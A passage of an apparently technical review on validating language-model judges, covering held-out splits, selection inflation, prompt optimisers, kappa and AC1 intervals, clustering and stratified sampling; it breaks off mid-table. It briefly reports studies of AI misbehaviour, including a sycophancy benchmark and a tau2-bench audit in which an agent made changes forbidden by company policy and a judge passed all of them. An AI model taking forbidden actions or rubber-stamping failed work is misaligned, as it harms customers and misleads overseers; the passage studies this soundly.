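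Their way of dividing the data is worth copying. They wrote the prompts using 11 televised debates, then scored them on 19 other debates and on 20 radio panels, a type of programme they had not used when designing the prompts. Sentences from one debate share speakers, vocabulary and subject, so a random split of sentences would have put very similar sentences on both sides. If half of Mara and Jonas's conversation went into the development set and half into the held-out set, a rule about "the folding one" would appear to work on new data when it only worked on the rest of the same conversation.

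### Ten labelled samples and thirteen candidate judges

Some researchers revise a prompt using far fewer labels than McNichols and colleagues had. Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025), in *DocTalk*, needed a judge to check whether a shopping assistant's reply took account of the customer's earlier requests. They had 73 test conversations, each with one to three such requests. For each request, the judge answered yes or no twice, once for the reply's introduction and once for its bullet points. This resembles an on-topic label with the customer's request as the topic. However, the judge labels part of a reply, and the reply has to use the information, not merely concern the same subject.

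Lee and colleagues revised the judge's prompt on 10 of the 73 conversations until precision and recall were both at least 80%. Those 10 conversations supply between 20 and 60 yes-or-no labels, and the researchers describe no separate test, so the 80% is only a development-set score. The 10 replies also came from Claude 3, whereas the judge went on to score replies from versions of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that may make different mistakes. The judge could well be good, because checking whether a reply mentions a smart thermostat is easy, but the 80% is too weak as evidence to support the researchers' conclusion that the judge is reliable.

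Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) also had few labels in *DIALFORK*, but they set some aside. They generated 36,278 conversations between a user and an assistant that was supposed to follow a set procedure, such as booking a hotel. In most, an added instruction makes the assistant leave the procedure at a turn the researchers chose. Thirty people judged 428 of these conversations, drawn from five tasks, and the researchers wanted a model to judge the rest.

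The researchers compared 13 candidates: five open models with two prompt wordings each, plus versions of three models with reasoning switched on. They used three of the five tasks to choose a candidate, then tested it, unchanged, on the other two, whose procedures were new to it. They picked Qwen3.6-35B with the same wording that the people had been given. A version of Gemma 4 with reasoning had done better on the first three tasks, but Gemma 4 had also generated the conversations, and the researchers didn't want a model to check its own work.

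The test used the 25 held-out conversations that several people had judged. It measured agreement on whether the assistant had carried out the added instruction, using Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that uneven labels distort less. The judge agreed with each person at 0.71, and the people agreed with one another at 0.59 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.86). Burdisso and colleagues therefore conclude only that the judge is within the range of human agreement, not that it outperforms people.

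They had inserted the departures themselves and knew where they were, so they could also check the judge in a way that most researchers can't. The judge confirmed the added instruction in 84% of the altered conversations from the 19 tasks that nobody had annotated, and in 83% of those from the five annotated tasks. The frozen judge therefore worked about as well on new tasks as on those used to select and test it, which the 25 conversations alone could not have shown.

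### Why the best score is too high

The best score among 13 candidates will tend to be too high even if nobody rewrites a prompt to fit the data. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts, each of which would label 85% of utterances correctly in the long run, and tries them on the same 100 utterances. By chance, some will score 82% and others 88%. The researcher keeps the prompt with the highest score, which on average will be about 90%. On new utterances, that prompt will average 85%.

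One prompt's score on *n* utterances has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / *n*), which is 3.6 percentage points for 100 utterances. The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.5 points.

Independent scores are the extreme case, because they require prompts whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. Ten rewordings of one prompt will mostly stumble over the same utterances, so their scores rise and fall together, and the best of them can't be much luckier than the rest. Ten identical prompts would produce no inflation at all. For prompts of equal accuracy, the inflation depends on *d*, the share of utterances on which any two of them give different labels:

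inflation ≈ 1.54 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

If two rewordings make mistakes independently, *d* is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.26. If they typically differ on only 6 utterances in 100, *d* is 0.06 and the inflation is about half as large.

| Utterances used to choose | Best of ten independent prompts | Best of ten similar prompts (*d* = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 92% | about 89% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 88% |
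| 400 | about 88% | about 86% |

Every prompt in the table has a true accuracy of 85%, so picking the top scorer does no harm. If some prompts were better than others, picking the top scorer would often help. In either case, it is a mistake to report the top score as that prompt's accuracy.

Revising by hand can inflate the score further, because the researcher has read the errors and written rules for them. In the extreme case, the revision draws on the test items themselves. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested this deliberately and found 95.3% accuracy when the test examples were available as feedback and 73.4% when they weren't.

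#### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisers run the whole loop without a person. A language model proposes new versions of the prompt, the software scores each one on labelled examples, and the best goes on to the next round. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far the selected prompt's score can be trusted. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and sorting bank customers' queries, then checked the results on 600 items that the loop never used.

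With 16 labelled items, the final prompt's score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a further analysis that allowed for luck in the starting prompt's score, the gap averaged about 14 points with 16 items, 7 with 64 and 2 with 256. The 64-item figure is the most relevant to a study with a few dozen labels, although these loops ran for up to 20 rounds and a person would probably stop sooner.

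The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On the question task, at least three quarters of the first-round rewrites were real improvements. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace, depending on the task and model. Most of the benefit is therefore likely to come from replacing a careless prompt with a competent one, and little from later adjustments to the wording.

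Other studies show that gains on a small development set can shrink or disappear on new data. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on 24 tasks still beat the original on 500 unseen ones, 0.78 to 0.70 on the study's quality score, but by less than it had on the 24. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges of AI-written clinical notes, new prompts gained five to seven points on 20 consultations and nothing on 47 others. *MAGE* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 62% to 34% after GEPA, a popular optimiser, revised the starting prompt using 30 training examples.

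A small development set can also hide a real difference between two prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 held-out examples were more than eight points apart.

Results hold up better with more labels. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 hospital notes and found little drop in agreement on 150 others. However, it measured agreement between different prompts, not agreement with people, so it shows that the results were stable but not that they were correct.

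These results make automatic prompt optimisation a poor use of 50 or 100 labels for a judge of on-topic utterances, unless the starting prompt is bad. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends scoring the original prompt on the held-out set before the search. The researcher then scores the winning prompt on that set once, after the search, and adopts it only if it beats the original. Hu and Tang found that scoring both prompts on 64 unused items removes the average bias from the estimated gain, although a single estimate is still typically off by about six points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for scores reported after a search, and this correction also relies on held-out data.

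### Freezing and rechecking the judge

A held-out result applies only to the exact judge tested. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the model version, prompt, rubric, answer scale, decoding settings (such as how much randomness the model is allowed) and threshold for a positive label as parts of the judge. Their judge decides whether posts on Meta's social network Threads match requests such as "more NBA news". They froze the judge, then had people label 300 of its request-post pairs without seeing its answers. People labelled 94.4% of the posts that the judge had called fully relevant as fully relevant too.

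They don't apply that figure to another experiment, in which the same judge scored posts from 0 to 1 and they counted a post as good at 0.8 or above. They call the result "judge-qualified yield" and don't claim that people would find the posts relevant, because the audit had tested only the judge's three-way labels. Similarly, a researcher who validates yes-or-no labels and later switches to a relevance score hasn't validated the score.

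Changing the model is a larger step than changing the scale. Companies can update a model without changing its name, which is one reason to record the exact version and to prefer a model whose weights anyone can download and keep. A prompt tuned for one model may also work badly with another. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared 23 ways of optimising a judge's prompt, using an OpenAI model and Google's open Gemma 4 as judges. Only two were among the best trade-offs between error and cost with both models.

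Agreement can fall when the conversations change, even if the judge stays the same. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. They simulated it with turns from German and English shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as bias and toxicity. The judge worked through 500 turns, and an optimiser revised its prompt at six points using only the turns already seen. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings. In one set of runs, with a method that rewrites the scoring rubric, the OpenAI judge's error was 58% lower than with the original prompt before the change, but 12% higher just after it.

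By the last stretch of turns, after further revisions, every method that Kleinkop and colleagues had kept was again ahead of the original prompt, although most had a smaller lead than before. The simulation supplied the correct human rating immediately after every turn, which no real project could do. They also tried revising the prompt whenever recent errors passed a threshold, and the most responsive version of this did better than a fixed schedule.

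A study of last year's meetings has a fixed corpus, so one held-out test drawn from the whole corpus is enough. A team that labels new meetings every month should also rerun the judge on the old held-out set, which takes little work and will reveal a change in the model. To detect changes in the conversations, the team has to hand-label new utterances. For example, Mara's colleagues might start discussing electric scooters, which the definition has no rule for.

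## What sixty to a hundred and fifty labels can show

Even a frozen judge's score on a held-out set depends partly on which utterances were sampled. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that question patients after cataract surgery. Simulated patients interrupted the chatbots, and a language model judged whether each chatbot had still asked about redness of the eye. Two people labelled 60 of the dialogues and agreed on every one. The judge matched them on 59, giving a kappa of 0.94 with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.00.

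A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. Here the true value is the kappa the judge would have on unlimited similar dialogues. The interval is wide because few of the 60 dialogues contained a failure. With 59 matches in 60, kappa comes to 0.942 only if the people gave the rarer label 10 times and the judge 11, or the reverse. The rarer label was almost certainly "not asked", since half the dialogues had no interruption and the chatbots hardly ever failed in those. So the evidence that the judge recognises a failure comes from only 10 or 11 dialogues.

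### Intervals for near-perfect scores

Ellis and colleagues calculated their interval with the bootstrap. This method draws 60 dialogues at random from the original 60, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates kappa for the new set and repeats the process, in this case 1,000 times. The interval usually runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. A resample leaves out the single disagreement with probability (59/60)⁶⁰, or about 0.36, so more than a third of the resampled kappas are exactly 1 and the interval extends to 1.00.

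The bootstrap cannot estimate uncertainty about agreement when a sample contains no disagreement. The two annotators agreed on all 60 dialogues, so every resample also showed perfect agreement, and the interval for their kappa ran from 1.000 to 1.000, as if they could never disagree.

The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If two labellers disagree on a fraction *e* of items in the long run, the probability that they agree on *n* items in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*, so 60 agreements out of 60 are compatible with disagreement on up to 5% of dialogues. With failures as rare as they were here, 5% disagreement would mean a kappa of only about 0.8.

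For a share such as 59/60, the most familiar interval is the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That gives 95.1% to 101.6%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true rate for which the observed share would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of from the sample. For an observed share *p* in *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

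(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Wilson interval is 91.1% to 99.7% for 59 out of 60, and 94.0% to 100% for 60 out of 60. Ellis and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their main results. When a patient changed the subject halfway through an answer about sensitivity to light, all four chatbots left out required advice in 30 dialogues out of 30, with an interval of 88.6% to 100%. The rule of three would give a slightly higher lower limit, 90%, because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval allows 2.5% on each.

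These intervals account only for chance in which dialogues were sampled. All 60 dialogues in the redness check concern the same question and come from the same simulator. A judge that does well on them could do worse on a different question or on recordings of real patients, and there is no way to detect that from these 60 labels.

### Intervals for other published checks

Many studies publish a kappa without an interval, but a reader can estimate one from the kappa, the observed agreement and the sample size. The standard error of kappa is approximately

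(1 − κ) × √(pₒ / (*n*(1 − pₒ))),

and the interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 times this. The approximation is poor near 1. For the redness check it gives 0.83 to 1.05, while the bootstrap gave 0.80 to 1.00. It works better for middling scores.

Three other studies of conversation give the figures the formula needs. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond with the right kind of conversational action, such as repeating themselves when someone didn't hear. Its judge's labels translate into a pass or fail for each response, and one person labelled 60 responses for comparison. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a chatbot kept to an appropriate position over five turns while the user pushed back. It checked 100 conversations in each of three scenarios: debates, questions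 that assume a stereotype, and questions that assume something false. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants in conversations with several speakers. Its judge decided whether each response met written criteria, and 11 people made 869 such decisions about 458 criteria.

None of these labels is an on-topic label, but each is a yes-or-no judgement on conversation, so the same statistics apply.

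| Check | Size | Observed agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues, redness question | 60 dialogues | 98.3% | 0.94 | 0.80–1.00 (published) |
| Ellis and colleagues, light-sensitivity advice | 60 dialogues | 96.7% | 0.93 | 0.83–1.00 (published) |
| Moore and colleagues, pass or fail | 60 responses | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Hong and colleagues, debates | 100 conversations | 98.4% | 0.92 | 0.79–1.00 |
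| Hong and colleagues, stereotypes | 100 conversations | 86.4% | 0.69 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Hong and colleagues, false assumptions | 100 conversations | 81.0% | 0.63 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Xiong and colleagues, criteria met | 869 labels | 82.6% | 0.63 | 0.57–0.69 (published) |

The intervals marked as published are the researchers' own. The others come from the formula, with upper limits capped at 1.00. The intervals for Hong and colleagues are cautious because they treat each five-turn conversation as one observation.

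Sixty labels are enough to show that a very good judge is not a poor one, but not which of two good judges is better. Moore and colleagues' main judge, Mistral Large, is unlikely to have a true kappa below about 0.8. They also tried Llama-3.3-70B on the same 60 responses. When they compared the specific actions instead of passes and fails, Llama matched the person on 51 responses and Mistral matched on 47. The two models gave different labels on only ten responses, so Llama's lead of four could easily be luck, whichever of those ten each model got right.

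A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't remove bias. Xiong and colleagues showed their annotators the judge's written evidence before asking for a label, which may have pulled the annotators towards the judge's decisions. If so, collecting 8,000 labels the same way would only have narrowed the interval around an inflated kappa.

### How many off-topic utterances a sample needs

The intervals around the judge's scores in the 100-utterance example are wide.

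| Score | Estimate | Based on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 100 utterances | 0.80–0.93 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 80 on-topic utterances | 0.88–0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 20 off-topic utterances | 0.39–0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 100 utterances | 0.38–0.81 |

The 80 on-topic utterances establish sensitivity fairly well. Specificity, which determines how often the judge lets digressions through, could be anywhere from poor to quite good, because only the 20 off-topic utterances provide evidence about it.

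The number of off-topic labels needed for a margin *d* around an expected specificity *p* is about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a specificity of 0.8 and a margin of 10 percentage points, the required number of off-topic utterances is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 61. If a fifth of the corpus is off-topic, a random sample needs about 300 utterances to include that many.

| Margin around a specificity of 0.8 | Off-topic labels needed | Random utterances if 20% are off-topic | Random utterances if 1.5% are off-topic |
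|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 27 | about 140 | about 1,800 |
| ±10 points | 61 | about 310 | about 4,100 |
| ±5 points | 246 | about 1,230 | about 16,400 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The last column uses the off-topic rate from StudyChat, where a random sample of 154 messages would typically contain two or three off-topic ones. About one in ten such samples would contain none. Measuring specificity to within 5 points would require hand-labelling almost all 16,851 messages in the collection.

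The calculation requires a guess at the specificity, and checking a worse judge takes more labels. If the true value is 0.6, as in the 100-utterance example, a margin of 10 points requires 92 off-topic labels instead of 61. It is therefore sensible to use a pessimistic guess.

With 100 random labels, it is easier to show that a judge is bad than that it is good. If the sample contains 20 off-topic utterances and the judge mislabels 12 of them, its specificity is almost certainly too low for finding digressions. Even if it labels all 20 correctly, its true error rate on off-topic utterances could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

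### Prevalence, kappa and Gwet's AC1

The two checks by Ellis and colleagues show how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. The light-sensitivity judge made two errors in 60 and the redness judge made one, yet their kappas are almost equal, and the judge with more errors has the narrower interval. Passes and fails were about equally common in the light-sensitivity set, so chance agreement was about 50%, compared with 71% in the redness set. Higher chance agreement leaves less room between chance and perfect agreement, so each error lowers kappa by more.

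The effect is severe when one label is very rare. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI that people describe on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 between annotators who agreed on most items. In these cases one annotator had given every item the same label, which makes kappa zero, as it does for the judge that always answers "on-topic". *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two questions, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. The second zero is wrong, because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 if both labels occur, and if only one occurs the formula divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) correctly reports kappa as undefined when only one label occurs.

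Many researchers respond by reporting AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement, pₑ, differently. For two labels,

pₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the average of the two labellers' rates of "on-topic". In the 100-utterance example, people use the label 80% of the time and the judge 84%, so *q* is 0.82 and pₑ is 0.295. AC1 is then (0.88 − 0.295) / 0.705, or 0.83, compared with a kappa of 0.59.

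Cohen's pₑ approaches 1 as one label becomes dominant, while Gwet's approaches 0, so AC1 stays high on one-sided data. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, along with the simulation study's recommendation to use AC1 for small samples with uneven labels. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main score for GPT-4o's relevance labels. In its clusters of search results where nearly all the labels are the same, kappa falls towards zero, while AC1 still differs from one cluster to another.

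*Multi-Label Agreement* reports an objection to AC1 from the statisticians Werner Vach and Oke Gerke, who hold that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and doesn't repair the original measure. Comparing the example judge with the one that always answers "on-topic" shows the practical consequences. Each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in every row.

| Share of corpus on-topic | Observed agreement, example judge | Kappa, example judge | AC1, example judge | AC1, judge that always answers "on-topic" |
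|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The judge that always answers "on-topic" has a kappa of 0 whatever the share of on-topic turns, but its AC1 is 0.76 when 80% of the corpus is on-topic. When that share is 95% or more, its AC1 is higher than that of the judge that can recognise some digressions. AC1 is high in these cases because the labels nearly always match, which doesn't help someone looking for digressions. For that purpose, the sharp drop in kappa is a reasonable sign that the sample contains little evidence of the judge's ability to tell the labels apart.

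Observed agreement measures how often two labellers give the same label on this particular corpus more directly than AC1 does, though AC1 is a reasonable addition for that purpose. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had two people label 200 simulated conversations for whether a speaker had slipped into the other speaker's role. They report both the observed agreement of 92% and the kappa of 0.72 because the labels were uneven. If the two people used the labels at similar rates, AC1 would be about 0.89, but it would add no information because it could be calculated from the other two figures.

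The counts of each kind of error are more useful than any of these coefficients. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tests models that decide which papers are relevant to a literature review. It uses AC1 for agreement between models but also reports "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant papers that a model wrongly excludes. An AC1 of 0.83 doesn't show how many relevant papers a model lost, but a reviewer who knows it lost 4 in 80 can decide whether that is acceptable.

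#### Verbal grades

Verbal grades make these problems worse. On Landis and Koch's scale, the interval for the 100-utterance example runs from below "moderate" to "almost perfect". Researchers also use the words differently. Hong and colleagues call their kappas of 0.69 and 0.63 "moderate", though both are "substantial" on that scale.

Some studies apply the grades to AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of models that locate events in videos, uses the guidelines for kappa to describe AC1 values from 0.78 to 0.95 as "substantial to near-perfect". By the same guidelines, the judge that always answers "on-topic" has "substantial" agreement with people when 80% of the corpus is on-topic. The grades are conventions, and those set for one coefficient have no clear meaning for another. It is better to give the coefficient's value, its interval and the table of counts.

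### Turns from the same conversation

The formulas so far treat each label as an independent draw from the corpus, but turns from one conversation aren't independent. If the judge fails to identify "the folding one" as a bicycle, it may mislabel six of Mara and Jonas's turns for the same reason, so those six errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

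1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of labelled turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. Suppose a researcher labels ten turns in each of ten conversations. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 100 labels are worth about 53 independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 27.

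This problem is worse for specificity, because off-topic turns come in runs. The 20 off-topic utterances in the example could come from just three stretches of small talk, and the 8 that the judge mislabelled could all come from one long story about Mara's train. The interval of 0.39 to 0.78 would then be too narrow.

Hong and colleagues' study shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. An observed agreement of 98.4% can't come from 100 yes-or-no labels, because 100 labels can only give a whole percentage. It fits 500 labels, one for each of five turns in 100 conversations. If all 500 were independent, the interval for the stereotype scenario would be 0.62 to 0.76. If the five turns in each conversation gave only as much information as one label, it would be 0.54 to 0.84. The right interval is probably in between, because a person and a judge who interpret a hedged reply differently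 on one turn will often, but not always, do so again on the next.

Xiong and colleagues' 869 labels are not independent, because two people usually labelled each criterion, each response had several criteria, and the 216 responses came from only five versions of the assistants. The published interval of 0.57 to 0.69 is only slightly wider than the 0.58 to 0.68 that 869 independent labels would give. Counting each response as a single observation would widen the interval to 0.52 to 0.74.

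A researcher can allow for clustering by resampling whole conversations in the bootstrap instead of single turns. Each resample then keeps related errors together, so the interval widens according to how strongly errors cluster within conversations. With only five or ten conversations, the resamples are too similar to one another for the interval to be trustworthy.

Spreading the labels across conversations from the start is better. One turn from each of 100 conversations gives nearly independent evidence, but the labeller has to read the earlier turns in all 100. Labelling ten neighbouring turns takes little more reading than labelling one. If reading the context takes most of the time, two or three well-separated turns per conversation is a sensible compromise. With three turns and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is only 1.2.

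### Stratified sampling

In a random sample, most of the labels go to common cases. Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups called strata and samples from each. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, presented at the search conference ECIR in 2026, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues used the judge's own labels to form the strata. This requires no extra labelling, since the judge has to label the whole corpus anyway.

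One study simulated checking relevance labels from three open models on three TREC collections. The simulation drew one document at a time, looked up the human label, and stopped when the 95% interval had a margin of 0.05 or less. For each draw, it picked a stratum with probability proportional to its size, so the sample had roughly the same make-up as the corpus. It needed fewer human labels because it estimated the error within each stratum and then combined the estimates.

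In the best case, the method cut the number of labels needed by about 85%, from 824 with simple random sampling to about 115. That case formed the strata using the model's probability for its answer as well as its labels. With the labels alone, the reduction ranged from 12% to 76%. These reductions are for estimating the average distance between the model's grade and the human grade, which for yes-or-no labels is the share of disagreements.

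The method worked much less well for kappa. On two collections it saved at most 20% of the labels. On the third, TREC Robust 2004, it needed 34% to 59% more labels than random sampling when each grade had its own stratum. More than 85% of the documents there fell into one stratum, and the formula for kappa needs a fair number of labels from every stratum. With one model, the estimate averaged 0.13 over ten runs when the true kappa was 0.21, an error larger than the 0.05 margin that the procedure was meant to guarantee.

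The large savings also depended on the judges making many errors, and making them much more often with some labels than with others. Their kappas with people were between 0.13 and 0.23. When sampling is proportional, stratification removes only the variation in errors that comes from differences between strata. In the 100-utterance example, 10% of the judge's on-topic labels and 25% of its off-topic labels are wrong. That difference is so small that stratifying by the judge's label would save only about 3% of the hand labels.

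#### Reweighting a stratified sample

Many researchers instead take equal numbers from each stratum to get more of the rare label, and then have to weight the results. Suppose the judge labels 8,400 of 10,000 utterances on-topic and the other 1,600 off-topic. The researcher draws 50 from each group and labels them by hand.

| | People: on-topic | People: off-topic | Each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
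| **Judge: on-topic** (50 drawn from 8,400) | 45 | 5 | 168 utterances |
| **Judge: off-topic** (50 drawn from 1,600) | 12 | 38 | 32 utterances |

Without weights, specificity seems to be 38 / (38 + 5) = 0.88. But the 5 missed digressions represent 5 × 168 = 840 utterances in the corpus, while the 38 correctly labelled ones represent 38 × 32 = 1,216. The weighted specificity is 1,216 / (1,216 + 840) = 0.59, so omitting the weights would make a judge that is poor at recognising digressions look good at it. Weighting raises sensitivity from 0.79 to 0.95 and observed agreement from 83% to 88%.

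The interval must also reflect the sampling design. *Whose Safety?* draws its 2,000 bootstrap resamples within each stratum, so every resample keeps that design. The researcher then applies the weights to each resample before calculating the score.

Moore and colleagues also deliberately oversampled the patterns that chatbots often fail, such as repeating a previous answer word for word. These patterns make up 45% of the 60 labelled responses but about 31% of the benchmark, so the reported 95% agreement describes the sample and not the whole benchmark. If the judge makes more errors on the difficult patterns, its agreement over the whole benchmark is higher than 95%, but three disagreements are too few to tell whether it does.

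Sampling equally from each stratum doesn't necessarily make the specificity estimate more certain. In the example, the interval for the weighted specificity of 0.59 is about 0.38 to 0.77, nearly the same as the interval for 100 random utterances. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 5 digressions that the judge called on-topic, because each represents 168 utterances. Sampling more of the utterances the judge called off-topic would show more precisely how many of those labels are correct, but not how many digressions the judge missed.

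A second judge with a different prompt could help the researcher find missed digressions with fewer hand labels. If it labels 400 of the 8,400 utterances off-topic, the researcher can put those 400 in a separate stratum and sample them at a higher rate. The remaining 8,000 still need a random sample, since both judges may have missed the same digressions.

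## Errors that a high agreement score can hide: two audited judges

A judge can have a high agreement score with a narrow interval and still rarely recognise the less common label. Two studies of judges show how this happens. In one, models checked feedback on students' programs, and in the other, a model decided whether a customer-service agent had handled a request properly. Both tasks are harder than telling whether a turn concerns Mara's bicycle, so an on-topic judge should make fewer errors, but a high agreement score can hide them in the same ways.

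### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write comments on the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Experts labelled all the comments from six of the models, nearly 6,000 in total. About 7.6% were invalid, because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

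Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. With "valid" as the positive class, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts on about 91% of comments. Calling every comment valid would give 92%. The judge's low kappa, 0.24, would reveal the problem, but choosing the judge with the highest kappa wouldn't necessarily select the one that catches the most invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. By the same calculation, its agreement would be about 81% and its kappa 0.22, both lower than for the hypothetical judge, which catches about half as many invalid comments.

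Majority voting helps little because it reinforces whatever most of the judges tend to do. If 14 judges each caught 25% of invalid comments and made their errors independently, at least half would reject an invalid comment only about 4% of the time. The real majority rejected 19.2%, because some comments were bad enough for many judges to notice. But more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent.

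Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This was an improvement, but it still caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. No veto could catch the invalid comments that every judge accepted. Jain and colleagues also needed the expert labels to find that four was the best threshold.

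Almost 10% of the judges' labels were missing because their replies didn't follow the required format. The majority rule counted missing labels against a comment, and its estimate of a model's share of valid comments was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing labels reduced the maximum error to 4.8 points. The veto, which ignores missing labels, was off by at most 2.8 points after the repairs. An on-topic judge's unusable replies also need a separate count, because software that records them as off-topic will lower the on-topic rate.

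### Correcting the estimated share

Jain and colleagues wanted to know what share of each model's comments was valid, which they call its precision. Write *g* for that share. A judge with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t* should then call this fraction of the comments valid:

*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *t*).

If 90% of a model's comments are valid, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 will accept 93.9% of all the comments (0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75). A perfect judge would accept the same percentage from a model whose comments were 93.9% valid. We can't tell these two cases apart from the judge's labels alone, so the method needs some human labels.

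The regression uses all the judges and models at once. It has 196 observed percentages, one for each pair of judge and model, and 42 unknowns: a share for each model, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge. The software searches for values that reproduce the 196 percentages, with a penalty for moving away from the values measured on the expert labels. The penalty is heaviest for specificity, the rate on which the judges did worst.

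Without expert labels, the largest error in a model's estimated share was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five models, the error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. Five models' comments come to about 5,000 labels, though the researchers call this a small amount of human annotation. Annotating comments from the five models they added to an existing dataset took an estimated 200 hours.

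The 1.2 is an average over six tests, each leaving out a different model. Predicting each model's share of valid comments from the average of the other five, without any judge, also does fairly well, with an average error of 2.3 points. The regression is more useful for an unusual model such as GPT-4, whose comments were only 86.5% valid. The average of the other five misses that figure by 7 points, while the regression's worst error with five labelled models was smaller than the best vote's 4.4 points on the same unrepaired data.

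The method assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model's comments. For a single judge, rearranging the equation gives the usual correction for an on-topic rate. Either way, the correction improves only the estimated share. It doesn't identify the invalid comments, so it can't help a researcher who wants to read the digressions.

### A judge that repeats its mistakes

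In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language-model agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and can change their records. The benchmark scores an episode mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini read each of 2,160 episode transcripts twice and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

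High self-agreement shows that little of a judge's error is random. When two runs give different labels, one of them is wrong, so a self-agreement of 98.2% implies an average error rate of at least 0.9%, but it sets no upper limit on that rate.

The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand, and Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the benchmark matched the human labels in 81.8% of episodes and the judge matched them in 58.4%. Passing every episode would have matched them in 56.8%.

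In 11 of the 120 episodes the agent made a change that the company's policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11. Im thought shortened transcripts might have caused this and repeated the test with full transcripts, stronger models and the policy document.

| Judge, with full transcripts | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
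|---|---|---|
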